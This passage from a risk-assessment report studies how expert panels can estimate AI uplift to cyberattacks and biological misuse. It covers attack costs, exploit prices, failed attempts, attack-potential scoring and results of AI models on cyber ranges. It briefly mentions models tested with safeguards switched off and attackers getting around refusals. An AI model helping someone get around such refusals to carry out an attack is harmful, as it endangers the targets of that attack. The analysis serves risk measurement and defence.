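They propose to track these changes as statisticians track inflation. A consumer price index follows the price of a basket of typical purchases. The "basket of cyber goods" would contain typical attack patterns, drawn from intelligence about real attacks, and evaluators would measure how much AI lowers the cost of each stage of each pattern. The paper selects seven patterns, after an analysis of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and looks for the stages where a lower cost would matter most.

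Suppose an attack costs $100,000, with $5,000 spent on studying the target, $80,000 on finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and $15,000 on everything else. If AI halved the cost of studying the target, the attack would be only 2.5% cheaper, while halving the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit would make it 40% cheaper, so exploit writing is the bottleneck. But if AI made exploit writing ten times cheaper, the attack would cost $28,000, and "everything else" would become the bottleneck, at more than half the total. A developer who still tested models only for exploit writing would then be testing the wrong step.

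The basket needs regular revision, because attackers will switch to whatever methods AI makes cheap. A larger problem is that a fall in cost can't yet be converted into a risk estimate, because nobody knows how many more attacks would follow if attacks became 40% cheaper. The increase would probably differ between criminals, who care about profit, and states, which may hardly notice the savings.

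### What WannaCry and EternalBlue took to make

Halstead and Righetti try to estimate how many hackers and months of work the WannaCry worm took. To estimate the cost of the EternalBlue exploit, they start from press reports that NSA analysts spent nearly a year on it, then assume a salary of $130,000 in 2012 and add 40% for the employer's other costs.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
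| WannaCry: months of work | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| WannaCry: hackers | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| WannaCry: person-months | 3 | 12 | 25 |
| EternalBlue: analysts for one year | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| EternalBlue: salaries | $130,000 | $390,000 | $650,000 |
| EternalBlue: total cost in 2012 dollars | $182,000 | $546,000 | $910,000 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many people were involved. The United States has indicted three North Koreans over WannaCry, but more may have worked on it, and the size of the NSA team is not public. Time and cost can in principle be checked against records, but in these two cases the records support only figures in calendar time, not in person-months or dollars.

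The two estimates also suggest a smaller gap between the tasks than the surveyed experts did, who often put it at ten times or more. Three analysts working for a year is 36 person-months, three times the middle figure for WannaCry, and the ranges overlap. The disagreement may arise partly because person-months count a month of an NSA specialist's time the same as a month of an ordinary hacker's, though the two are not equivalent.

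Market prices are a second way to estimate cost. Brokers who resell to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an exploit of this class, and Halstead and Righetti think EternalBlue would be worth millions today, plausibly around $10 million. Their high estimate of its development cost is only about $1.3 million in 2026 dollars. They treat the price as an upper bound on the cost because it includes the seller's profit, which can be very large when few people can supply the product. A rising price is therefore hard to interpret. One broker, Crowdfense, raised its highest offer from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, which may mean that better security has made exploits harder to write, or that buyers now gain more from owning one.

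An exploit's price is a more reliable upper bound on development cost for the trade as a whole than for any one exploit. A developer who has spent $2 million on an exploit worth $1 million will still sell it, since the money is already spent. Over time, however, prices have to cover the developer's costs, including those of failed projects. Suppose a team spends $300,000 on each project and one project in five produces a usable exploit. Each usable exploit then costs $1.5 million on average, but someone who reconstructed only the successful project would report $300,000. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that their figure for EternalBlue may be too low for this reason. A question to experts should specify whether to include the cost of failed projects. For an attacker who has yet to start, the relevant figure is the $1.5 million, which includes it.

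Prices are more informative about who can complete the step. Halstead and Righetti argue that if even a small share of the million or so hackers in the two lowest tiers could write such exploits, the supply would be very large and prices would collapse. Prices in the millions are therefore decent evidence that these hackers could not write them, at least before AI models became good at it.

AI can also change the time and the cost of a step by very different amounts. Suppose a specialist would need five months to find a certain flaw, and an AI model finds it in three days but uses $100,000 worth of computing. The model saves almost five months but hardly any money, because $100,000 pays for about five months of one person's work at the salary and overhead that Halstead and Righetti use for a present-day NSA analyst. A panel asked about only time or only money would therefore give an incomplete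 account of how much AI helps.

### When there is no average time

An average time to complete a step has no meaning if many attackers would never complete it, however long they worked. In the second wave of the worm survey, the median security expert gave a team of ten experienced hackers a 1% chance of developing an exploit like EternalBlue with 12 months of effort, while the median superforecaster gave the team a 25% chance. Anyone who agrees with the security experts cannot sensibly answer "How many months would this team need?"

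Averaging only over the groups that succeed can make a step appear harder when AI has made it easier. Suppose that 10 groups in 100 can complete a step, in 3 months on average. AI then enables another 30 groups to complete it in 9 months, without speeding up the first 10. The average time among successful groups rises from 3 months to 7.5, although four times as many groups can now complete the step.

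McQueen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their third process always ends in success. That is reasonable for a computer in whose software new flaws are found every month, because even a novice can wait for an easy one. It would be a poor assumption for a step that is beyond the attacker's abilities. It is better to ask experts when a tenth of such groups would have succeeded and when half would have, and to allow "never" as an answer. This amounts to asking for several probabilities with different deadlines.

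### What money cannot buy

Asking about cost has a related problem, because some steps are not for sale to an attacker at any price. The brokers' prices are for sales to governments, and a criminal with $7 million might find nobody willing to sell. Even buyers whom sellers accept have trouble testing the code before they buy, since a seller who hands it over has given away what makes it valuable. Buyers who can't test an exploit offer less for it, and sellers of the best exploits may then stay out of the market.

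After the Shadow Brokers' leak, money was hardly an obstacle to building a worm. EternalBlue was free, as was nearly all the other software, and code to encrypt or wipe a victim's files now typically sells for about $1,000. Yet states carried out both major attacks. Halstead and Righetti infer that most or all of the non-state hackers who would have released such a worm were unable to build one in the month or two after the leak. They lacked skilled labour, and someone planning a crime can't easily advertise for it.

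Most of an attack's cost can lie outside its technical steps. The code for Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, cost an estimated $3 million to $20 million, but the whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including replica centrifuges for testing and extensive work by human spies. Experts who priced only the software would have underestimated the total by a factor of at least 50. Another group with a billion dollars would still have had to find and recruit its own spies.

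The cost of developing an exploit doesn't include what an attacker loses by using it. Russia or North Korea may have had exploits of their own in 2017 and kept them for espionage, because releasing one in a worm would have exposed it. An attacker lost little by using the leaked code, which was about to lose its value anyway.

Secrecy has a similar effect on estimates of AI uplift. The NCSC found that the AI-driven attacks of autumn 2026 were cheap but noisy, which made them easy to detect. An intruder who wants to stay in a network for a year cannot use that method, so a question about cost has to specify whether the attacker needs to remain unnoticed.

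## Asking how many attempts fail before one succeeds

A laboratory biologist may not know the probability that a procedure works, but may well remember that it usually takes three or four tries. People also find it hard to picture the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance, and may find it easier to tell 99 failures before a success from 49. Evaluators who repeatedly test people or AI models record failed tries, so an analyst can sometimes compare a panel's answers with data.

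A failed attempt in a laboratory also uses up materials and perhaps a week of work, and a failed intrusion may alert the victim. An attacker who succeeds on the tenth attempt has taken more risks than one who succeeds on the first, but the answer to a question about eventual success would be the same for both.

### From a chance per attempt to a number of failures

Suppose every try at a step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The attacker then needs 1/p tries on average, including the successful one, so the expected number of failures is

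(1 − p)/p

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an average of (1 − p)/p attempts fail before the first success. At p = 0.2, that is 4 failures. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for five attempts at p = 0.2 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

An expert who says that about four attempts fail before one succeeds may mean the average or the median, and the two imply different chances of success. If four is the average, each attempt has a 20% chance, and about a third of attackers who make five attempts fail every time. The average also includes the roughly one attacker in nine who fails ten times or more. If four is the median, half of attackers succeed by their fifth attempt, and the chance per attempt is only 13%.

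### Attackers with different chances

The formula for the expected number of failures doesn't hold if attackers have different chances of success. Suppose half of them have a 40% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average chance on the first try is still 20%, but only 46% of attackers succeed within five tries, and the expected number of failures is infinite because half of the attackers would never stop failing.

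| Chance per attempt | Succeed on first try | Succeed within 5 tries | Succeed within 20 tries | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 20% | 67% | 99% | 4 |
| 35% for half, 5% for half | 20% | 56% | 82% | 10.4 |
| 40% for half, 0% for half | 20% | 46% | 50% | Infinite |

A panel asked only about the first try would give the same answer in all three cases. Asking for the number of failures might not help either, because experts mostly know of attackers who eventually succeeded. In the last case, those attackers failed 1.5 times on average, so the step looks easier than it does when every attacker has a 20% chance.

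A failure is also evidence about the attacker's ability. In the last case, someone who has failed five times is probably one of those who can never succeed, and their sixth try has only about a 3% chance of working. A better question is how many of 100 such attackers would succeed on the first try, within five tries and within twenty, and how many never would.

### When a failure can end the attack

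Real attackers can't always keep trying, because a failure may expose them. Let d be the probability that a failed try ends the attempt, for example because the victim notices and closes the way in. On each try, the attacker succeeds with probability p, or fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d) and is back where they started. The probability S of succeeding eventually therefore satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

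S = p/(p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (p = 0.2) and each failure has a 10% chance of being discovered and ending the attack (d = 0.1), an attacker with unlimited tries has a 71% chance of eventually succeeding. Without discovery, that chance would be 100%. If half of the attackers have a 40% chance per attempt and half have none, the average is still 20%, but with the same risk of discovery only 43% of the whole group eventually succeed.

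AI could reduce the number of failures and still make the attacker less likely to succeed. Suppose it doubles the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 40%, but its noisier methods raise the share of failures that lead to discovery from a tenth to half. The expected number of failures, ignoring discovery, falls from 4 to 1.5, but the probability of eventual success also falls, from 71% to 57%. This is a real possibility, since the NCSC found that the AI-driven attacks of autumn 2026 were easy to detect.

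The risk of discovery depends heavily on where the attacker fails. Someone who tests an exploit on their own copy of the software can fail a thousand times without the victim knowing, but may get only one or two tries on the victim's network. A question about failed attempts has to specify where the attempts take place.

### Learning, and what counts as one attempt

Attackers also learn from failure. Suppose the chance of success is 10% on the first try and rises by ten percentage points after each failure. The attacker then has an 85% chance of succeeding within five tries, and fails 2.7 times on average before succeeding. An analyst who assumed that the chance stayed at 10% would calculate 41% and 9 failures.

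Attackers learn from earlier tries, which makes their later tries more likely to work. But attackers also differ in ability, and the most able tend to succeed early and stop, so the later tries in a record succeed less often. These two effects can cancel out, so a steady success rate from one try to the next is weak evidence that the simple formula applies.

One attacker can benefit from another's attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one AI model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. An expert who assumes that nobody has attacked the target before would overestimate the number of failures in such a case.

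It is often unclear what counts as one attempt. The thief at the office cabinet could be making one attempt per code or one per night, and a criminal who sends the same deceptive email to 10,000 people could be making one attempt or 10,000. Either definition can work, but the chance per attempt and the number of attempts have to use the same one. Experts who choose different definitions without saying so can disagree by a factor of thousands while picturing the same attack.

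### Repeated runs of AI models

Tests of AI models come closest to the simple formula, because an evaluator can start the same model from the same position many times. The UK's AI Security Institute does this on its cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. The institute thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs.

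The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the model completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

"Zero Energy", the range that two OpenAI models beat in December, has stronger security controls and no route that its designers deliberately left open. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.

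The table converts some of these results into expected failures, with 95% confidence intervals that treat the runs as independent.

| Model and range | Runs completed | Chance per run | Expected failures before a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 30% (7–65%) | 2.3 (0.5–14) |
| Newer Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 60% (26–88%) | 0.7 (0.1–2.8) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, "Zero Energy" | 12 of 12 | 100% (74–100%) | 0 (0–0.4) |

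Ten runs give a poor estimate of the number of failures when the chance of success is low. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs, while the institute's May figure was 3 of 10. That one extra success cuts the expected number of failures before a success from 4 to 2.3. The calculation gives no number for GPT-5.6 Sol on "Zero Energy".

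When most runs fail, the number of steps completed is more informative than the number of failed runs. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average in April. Three runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A count of failures would treat a run that stopped after 18 steps like one that stopped at the first. To get the chance of success per attempt at a single step, an analyst would have to count the failed attempts in the logs, because even a completed run may include many failures at one step.

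The length of a run is also a choice. The institute stopped each run on "The Last Ones" at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so a longer run would probably have had a better chance of success and would still have counted as one attempt.

Failed runs can be very cheap. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, but if the model always got stuck at the same step, all 71 would fail. The institute notes that it's impossible to tell from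 a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for that step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Extra tries seem more likely to help with the second problem, because luck may play a larger part in it.

When attempts cost so little, discovery may be the main limit on an attacker, and these tests don't measure it. On "The Last Ones", a model is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. If every failed run had a 50% chance of ending the attack, a model with a 30% chance of success per run would eventually succeed only 46% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching "Zero Energy" either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The formula for discovery doesn't help with 12 successes out of 12, because it counts only the risk from failures, and a defender might also have noticed and stopped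 a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

### A laboratory trial with unlimited attempts

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) has the best record of repeated attempts in biology. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work on five tasks with low-risk materials. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants had no instructor and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

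Hong and colleagues' main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They also recorded success at each task, an intermediate milestone, the furthest step reached, the time to success and the number of attempts. METR (2026) points out that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, whereas a cyber range run involves only the model.

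The table shows the number of attempts next to the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary.

| Task | Succeeded, internet only | Succeeded, with AI | Median attempts to succeed, internet only | Median attempts to succeed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
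| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

About four in five participants succeeded at measuring liquids and fewer than one in ten at measuring RNA, yet judged by the number of attempts, measuring liquids was the hardest task and measuring RNA one of the easiest. Most participants never succeeded at the last three tasks, so the medians for those tasks describe only the few who did, and they may have been unusually able. Participants also had less time for some tasks. The RNA task opened only at the 23rd session, so anyone who would have needed ten attempts may have run out of time.

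Hong and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured time. They plotted the share of all participants who had succeeded by each day, and gave no median time for the last three tasks because fewer than half the participants succeeded. A similar curve for attempts would show how many participants had succeeded by their first, second or third try, and how many gave up.

Even in a trial this careful, the definition of an attempt matters. To succeed at growing cells, participants had to submit good samples from three successive generations. A median of three attempts means that the typical successful participant with AI had no failures if each sample counts as an attempt, but two failures if an attempt is the whole series. Staff also scored only submitted samples, so they would not have counted a bad culture that a participant threw away.

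### Attempts at a step and attacks per year

Tries at a step are different from the attacks an attacker launches in a year, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* counts separately. If a group fails completely at an early step such as finding a target, no attack begins, and in SaferAI's model this counts as fewer attacks per year, not a lower probability of success.

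Confusing the chance of success per try with the chance per target can produce impossible results. Suppose a group attacks 200 companies a year and tries up to five times to get into each, with a 20% chance per try. It gets into 67% of them, or about 134. An analyst who multiplied 200 by 20% would get 40. Because the group stops once it gets in, it makes about 670 tries in total rather than 1,000. An analyst who counted each try as an attack and applied the 67% would get about 450 break-ins at 200 companies. A question about the step therefore has to state whether the probability covers one try or all the tries against one target.

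## Asking what skill the step requires

A security consultant may be quite sure that a beginner would fail at a step and a good professional would succeed, even if they don't know whether an intruder's chance of completing it is 20% or 40%. Practitioners often talk about difficulty this way, and they can say that a step "takes an expert" without estimating a probability. Describing steps by skill also fits AI developers' capability thresholds, which often refer to help for novices.

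Skill levels are also easy to combine across the steps of an attack. The simplest rule is to give the whole pathway the skill level of its hardest step. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than 30 ways of drawing attacks as diagrams, groups the necessary skill level with cost and time, which analysts can work out for a whole attack by a simple procedure. Probabilities need extra assumptions, such as that the steps are independent.

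It is hard to define "expert" and to compare an expert with, say, an amateur who has six months to spare.

### The attack potential rating

The most developed answer comes from the Common Criteria, an international framework for testing the security of IT products. Its manual for evaluators is the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CCMB, 2022). An evaluator who finds a possible attack scores five things the attack requires and adds up the points. The total is the "attack potential" an attacker needs.

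| What the attack requires | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: the attack is impossible |
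| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware, the classic attacks and the tools for devising new ones. Knowledge is "restricted" if the manufacturer shares it under a confidentiality agreement, and "critical" if only a few people have it. The window of opportunity is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples of it.

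| Total points | Attack potential required |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

Suppose the office cabinet now has an electronic lock. An evaluator finds that an expert could open it after three weeks of work, and a proficient person after four months. Either would need restricted design documents, a few hours with the lock and some specialised equipment.

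| | Expert | Proficient person |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 13 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 (Moderate) | 24 (High) |

The evaluator looks for the minimum attack potential needed for an attack to succeed, so the lock's rating is 18. If its maker claims that it resists attackers with Moderate potential, the lock fails the evaluation. It could still pass if the maker claimed only resistance to attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential.

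The methodology is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 18045. CCMB's annex with the two tables is only guidance, but the annex on vulnerability assessment is binding in the final draft of the standard's latest edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025).

Car makers use the same idea. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, engineers rate how feasible each attack path is. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists the four possible ratings, from "high" for an attack that takes little effort to "very low" for one that takes very high effort. One way to reach the rating is to score the five factors above. "High" has opposite meanings in the two schemes, because a High attack potential means a hard attack and a high feasibility means an easy one. A panel with members from both fields could easily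 confuse the two meanings.

Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against the vehicle standard, note that the standard recommends three methods but does not specify exactly how to determine the rating. Two companies could therefore rate the same attack differently and both comply.

The vehicle scheme doesn't use probabilities. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software company itemis, defends this by arguing that attackers don't roll dice but take the path of least effort. That may well be how attackers choose a path, but luck still affects whether they succeed. The thief with ten hours to try codes on the combination lock may have no easier way in, and still fails 64% of the time. CCMB acknowledges that its basic model leaves out attacks that depend on an unlikely event, and lets evaluators adjust the rating for them.

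### What happens when ranks are added

Layman, proficient and expert are ranks, which put people in order but do not show how far apart their skills are. To add points, an evaluator has to assume those distances. In CCMB's table, going from layman to proficient adds as many points as going from proficient to expert, and each adds as many as a second month of work.

Changing the number of points between skill ranks can reverse which attack appears harder. Suppose one attack takes an expert a week and another takes a proficient person two months, and neither requires anything else. The expert's attack scores 7 and the proficient person's scores 10, so the second appears harder. If an expert were worth 10 points rather than 6, the scores would be 11 and 10, and the first would appear harder. The ranks would be in the same order with either value, and nothing in the definition of an expert favours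 6 over 10.

CCMB warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the type of technology, as other bodies have done. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has its own final table and treats access to samples as a separate factor. The standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) describes another table, for image recognition by deep learning. An analyst who wanted to score the steps of a biological attack would also need new points, and choosing them would mean inventing numbers, which skill levels were supposed to avoid.

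Skill also has little weight in the total. An attack that needs experts in two fields for one day, and nothing else, scores 8 and counts as Basic, the lowest level. An attack that takes a layman seven months scores 19 and counts as Moderate, two levels higher. The rating may still be useful for certifying products, but it would mislead a panel that wanted to know which attacks are beyond a novice.

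Adding points also implies that more of one factor can make up for less of another. This is often true, and CCMB gives the example of expertise or equipment saving time. But two attacks with the same total can require quite different attackers. A layman who works for four months and then needs a few hours with the product scores 14. So does a team of experts from different fields that needs a week, a few hours with the product and specialised equipment. A patient amateur could carry out the layman's attack but not the team's. If AI supplied the missing expertise, many more people could carry out the team's attack, while the number able to carry out the layman's would hardly change.

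In CCMB's scheme, the evaluator adds the scores unless the attacker can't get enough access, for example because the attack takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week. In that case, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible, whatever the other scores. A lack of skill can also rule out an attack. The median security expert in the worm survey gave even experienced hackers almost no chance of developing an exploit like EternalBlue.

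Skill ranks are easier to defend when only their order matters. A panel can say that one step needs more skill than another, or that professionals could carry out a step but amateurs could not. If three members answer "proficient", "expert" and "expert", the median is "expert". An average would depend on the points assigned to each rank.

### Experts in different fields

A rating of "expert" also needs to name the field of expertise. Suppose a panel rates each of an attack's three steps as requiring an expert. The steps might need a programmer who can find flaws in software, an engineer who can tamper with hardware, and someone who can talk employees into revealing their passwords. If one attacker in 100 is an expert in each field, and expertise in one is unrelated to expertise in the others, only one attacker in a million can complete all three steps alone. If all three steps need the same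 kind of expert, one attacker in 100 can, even though the panel's ratings are the same.

CCMB accounts for attacks that need expertise in several fields through its "multiple experts" level, which evaluators may use only if the fields are strictly different, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. A second field adds two points, and a third adds none. Several proficient people still count as proficient. This method is crude, but it does apply to the attack as a whole. A panel that rates each step separately would never use the "multiple experts" level, because each step on its own needs only one expert.

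Attackers can recruit partners, and a criminal group of ten may cover all three fields. The question therefore has to specify the field for each step and whether the attacker is one person or a team.

### Skill that comes from practice

Some skill is tacit, which means people acquire it by doing the work and can't fully put it into words. A locksmith who opens a good key lock in ten minutes could explain the principle to a beginner in less time, but the beginner still couldn't open the lock.

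Researchers often define skill by education, partly because they can find out how many people hold a degree. But a degree is weak evidence of tacit skill. Righetti estimates that only 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, the highest level on the scale, could currently make a virus. CCMB's definitions have a similar weakness because they describe what a person is familiar with. Read literally, they would count someone as an expert who had studied for years but never carried out an attack.

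It would be better to describe what the attacker has already done than to give a qualification or job title. "Has worked unsupervised in a cell culture laboratory for two years" is more informative than "has a degree in biology", and "has found and reported several serious software flaws" is more informative than "is a security professional". However, nobody publishes the number of people who fit such descriptions, so an analyst who wants to know how many attackers could complete the step would have to estimate that separately.

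The question also has to say when the attacker has the skill. A layman with a year to prepare may be proficient by the time they reach the step. CCMB notes that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the expertise an attack needs. If one expert pictures the attacker on the first day and another a year later, they will give different levels for the same step. Stating the attacker's skill at the start, along with the effort budget, avoids this.

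### Who could do it, and who usually does

"What skill does this step require?" can mean the minimum skill needed to do it or the typical skill of those who do it, and the two can differ greatly. States carried out both of the big worm attacks of 2017, so the typical attacker was very capable. But past attacks also reflect who wanted to attack, and less capable groups that could have built a worm may have had no reason to.

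CCMB's evaluators look for the minimum skill required. This makes sense for a product on sale to the public, because once someone has found an attack and written down the steps, other people can repeat it on their own copies. For other purposes, the minimum can be almost meaningless, because in a large enough population somebody at every skill level will succeed.

Righetti estimates that AI raises the share of people who could make a virus from 20% to 40% among biologists with doctorates, from 1% to 11% among science graduates and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else. An expert who agreed with all these numbers would still give different answers depending on how the question was worded, as the table shows for four questions.

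| Question | At present | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest level at which anyone could do it? | No relevant degree | No relevant degree |
| What is the lowest level at which at least one in ten could do it? | Doctorate | Bachelor's degree |
| What is the lowest level at which at least half could do it? | None of them | None of them |
| How many people could do it? | 430,000 | About 4.3 million |

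The number of capable people rises tenfold, before allowing for those who would be caught, but the answers to two of the three questions about skill stay the same. The answer to the question about one in ten changes, but only because the share of science graduates passes 10%. If that share had risen to 9%, the answer would still have been "doctorate".

A question about skill therefore needs to specify the share of people at a given level who would succeed, such as "at what level would at least one person in ten complete this step within three months?" This keeps most of the appeal of asking about skill, because the expert still answers with a level. But to give that answer, the expert has to think about what share of people at different levels could complete the step, and an analyst who can get those shares directly will learn more from them.

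### Knowledge from AI without the practice

Most people who know what an expert knows have spent years doing the work, so knowledge and practice usually go together. An AI chatbot can separate them by giving a beginner much of the knowledge without the hands-on practice.

In the laboratory trial with novices, the group with AI did better at growing human cells but not at assembling DNA. Advice may therefore help much more with some laboratory tasks than with others, although the trial does not show whether lack of practice was the reason.

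If a panel answers that AI turns a layman into a proficient person, it could mean that the layman now has a proficient person's knowledge or that they can now do a proficient person's work. The difference may be small in a cyberattack, since an AI agent can explain the work and also do much of it, but in a laboratory someone still has to handle the samples. An analyst could ask separately what the attacker needs to know beforehand and what they need to have practised, with and without AI.

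An analysis can also easily count the help from AI twice. Suppose a step requires an expert, the attacker is a layman, and AI makes up for one level of skill. The attacker with AI is then as good as a proficient person and still fails. But if one part of the analysis lowers the requirement from expert to proficient, and another raises the attacker from layman to proficient, the attacker appears to succeed. The question should either cover only the skill the attacker must have without counting the AI, or treat the AI as part of the attacker and leave the requirement unchanged.

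CCMB's scheme allows a third treatment, in which the AI counts as equipment. According to the manual, expertise matters less when other people create attack tools that need little skill and distribute them freely. Suppose a step takes an expert three months and requires restricted documents, which gives 19 points, or Moderate. With a certain AI model, a layman who has the documents can do it in a week. If anyone can download the model, it is standard equipment and the total falls to 4, or Basic. If the developer releases it only to selected customers, it counts as bespoke equipment because its distribution is controlled, and the total is 11, or Enhanced-Basic. A model that is open to the public but refuses harmful requests fits neither category well, because the attacker first has to find a way around the refusals.

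AI can save a great deal of time without changing the skill that a step requires. If an expert with AI needs one week instead of three months, but a less skilled person with AI still fails, the correct answer to the skill question is "expert" with or without AI.

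## When one quantity can be converted into another

Analysts convert estimates of one quantity into another, mostly between probability and time, but each conversion needs an assumption that the experts may not share. If real attack steps were as simple as the combination lock on the office cabinet, it would hardly matter which quantity a panel estimated, because an analyst could work out the others.

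### The chance of success at each level of effort

Suppose an attacker has completed the earlier steps and is working on the next one against a stated target. The chance that the attacker has completed this step, plotted against total effort, forms a curve that never falls. The thief's curve rises in a straight line from 0%, passes 36% at ten hours and reaches 100% just before hour 28. The laboratory trial with novices produced measured curves of this kind.

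Each quantity in the earlier sections gives part of the information in this curve. A step probability is the curve's height at one effort budget. An ability share is a height on the curve for a whole tier of attackers. The median time is where the curve reaches 50%. The average time depends on the entire curve, and it doesn't exist if the curve levels off below 100%.

AI can move the curve to the left, so that attackers succeed sooner, or raise the level at which it flattens out, so that more of them eventually succeed. If a panel says that AI raises the chance of success within three months from 10% to 20%, either change could be the reason.

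*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) describes a model from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that gives each step of an attack a distribution of times to success and calculates probabilities from it. The distribution reflects both the attacker's abilities and the defender's security measures. The probability of completing the step within an hour is the share of the distribution that falls within the first hour. Expert panels usually supply only one such probability, so the analyst has to guess the rest of the distribution.

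### The constant-rate conversion

The usual guess is that an attacker who has not yet succeeded has the same chance in every hour of work. If λ is the rate of success, the chance of having succeeded by time t is

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

which an analyst can rearrange to get the rate from a probability:

λ = −ln(1 − p)/t

If a step has a constant success rate λ, the average time to success is 1/λ. For example, a 26% chance of success within three months gives a rate of about 0.1 per month and an average of ten months.

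Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, use this formula to add time to attack trees. They state that it implies an attacker "always succeeds" given enough time. Under the formula, a step with a 5% chance of success in ten hours would have a 95% chance in 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. When they apply the method to an attack by a malicious insider, they find that the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. That result follows from the formula and is not evidence about insiders. They also describe p as the "eventual probability of success", which doesn't fit a curve that always rises to 100%.

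The constant rate is wrong even for the combination lock, because the thief never repeats a code and each failure makes the next try more likely to work. An analyst who knew only that the thief has a 36% chance in ten hours would calculate an average time of 22 hours and a 71% chance by hour 28. The true average is 14 hours, and the door is certain to be open by hour 28.

Real attackers may also change their methods after a failure. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) models attempts that are not independent, because a failed sophisticated attack is more likely to be followed by another sophisticated one. The success rate can also fall over time as the most able attackers succeed and drop out.

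At a probability of 100%, the formula gives an infinite rate and an average time of zero. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that even an exploit that is certain to work takes some time to use. An analyst who knows only that a criminal group always succeeds therefore can't work out how many hours the group spends preparing its tools.

### Three curves for a ten-month step

Suppose an expert says that a step takes ten months on average. The table shows three things the expert might have in mind.

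| What the expert has in mind | Chance by month 3 | Chance by month 12 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate of success is constant | 26% | 70% | 10 months |
| Nearly everyone takes 9 to 11 months, and 2% take more than a year | About 0% | 98% | 10 months |
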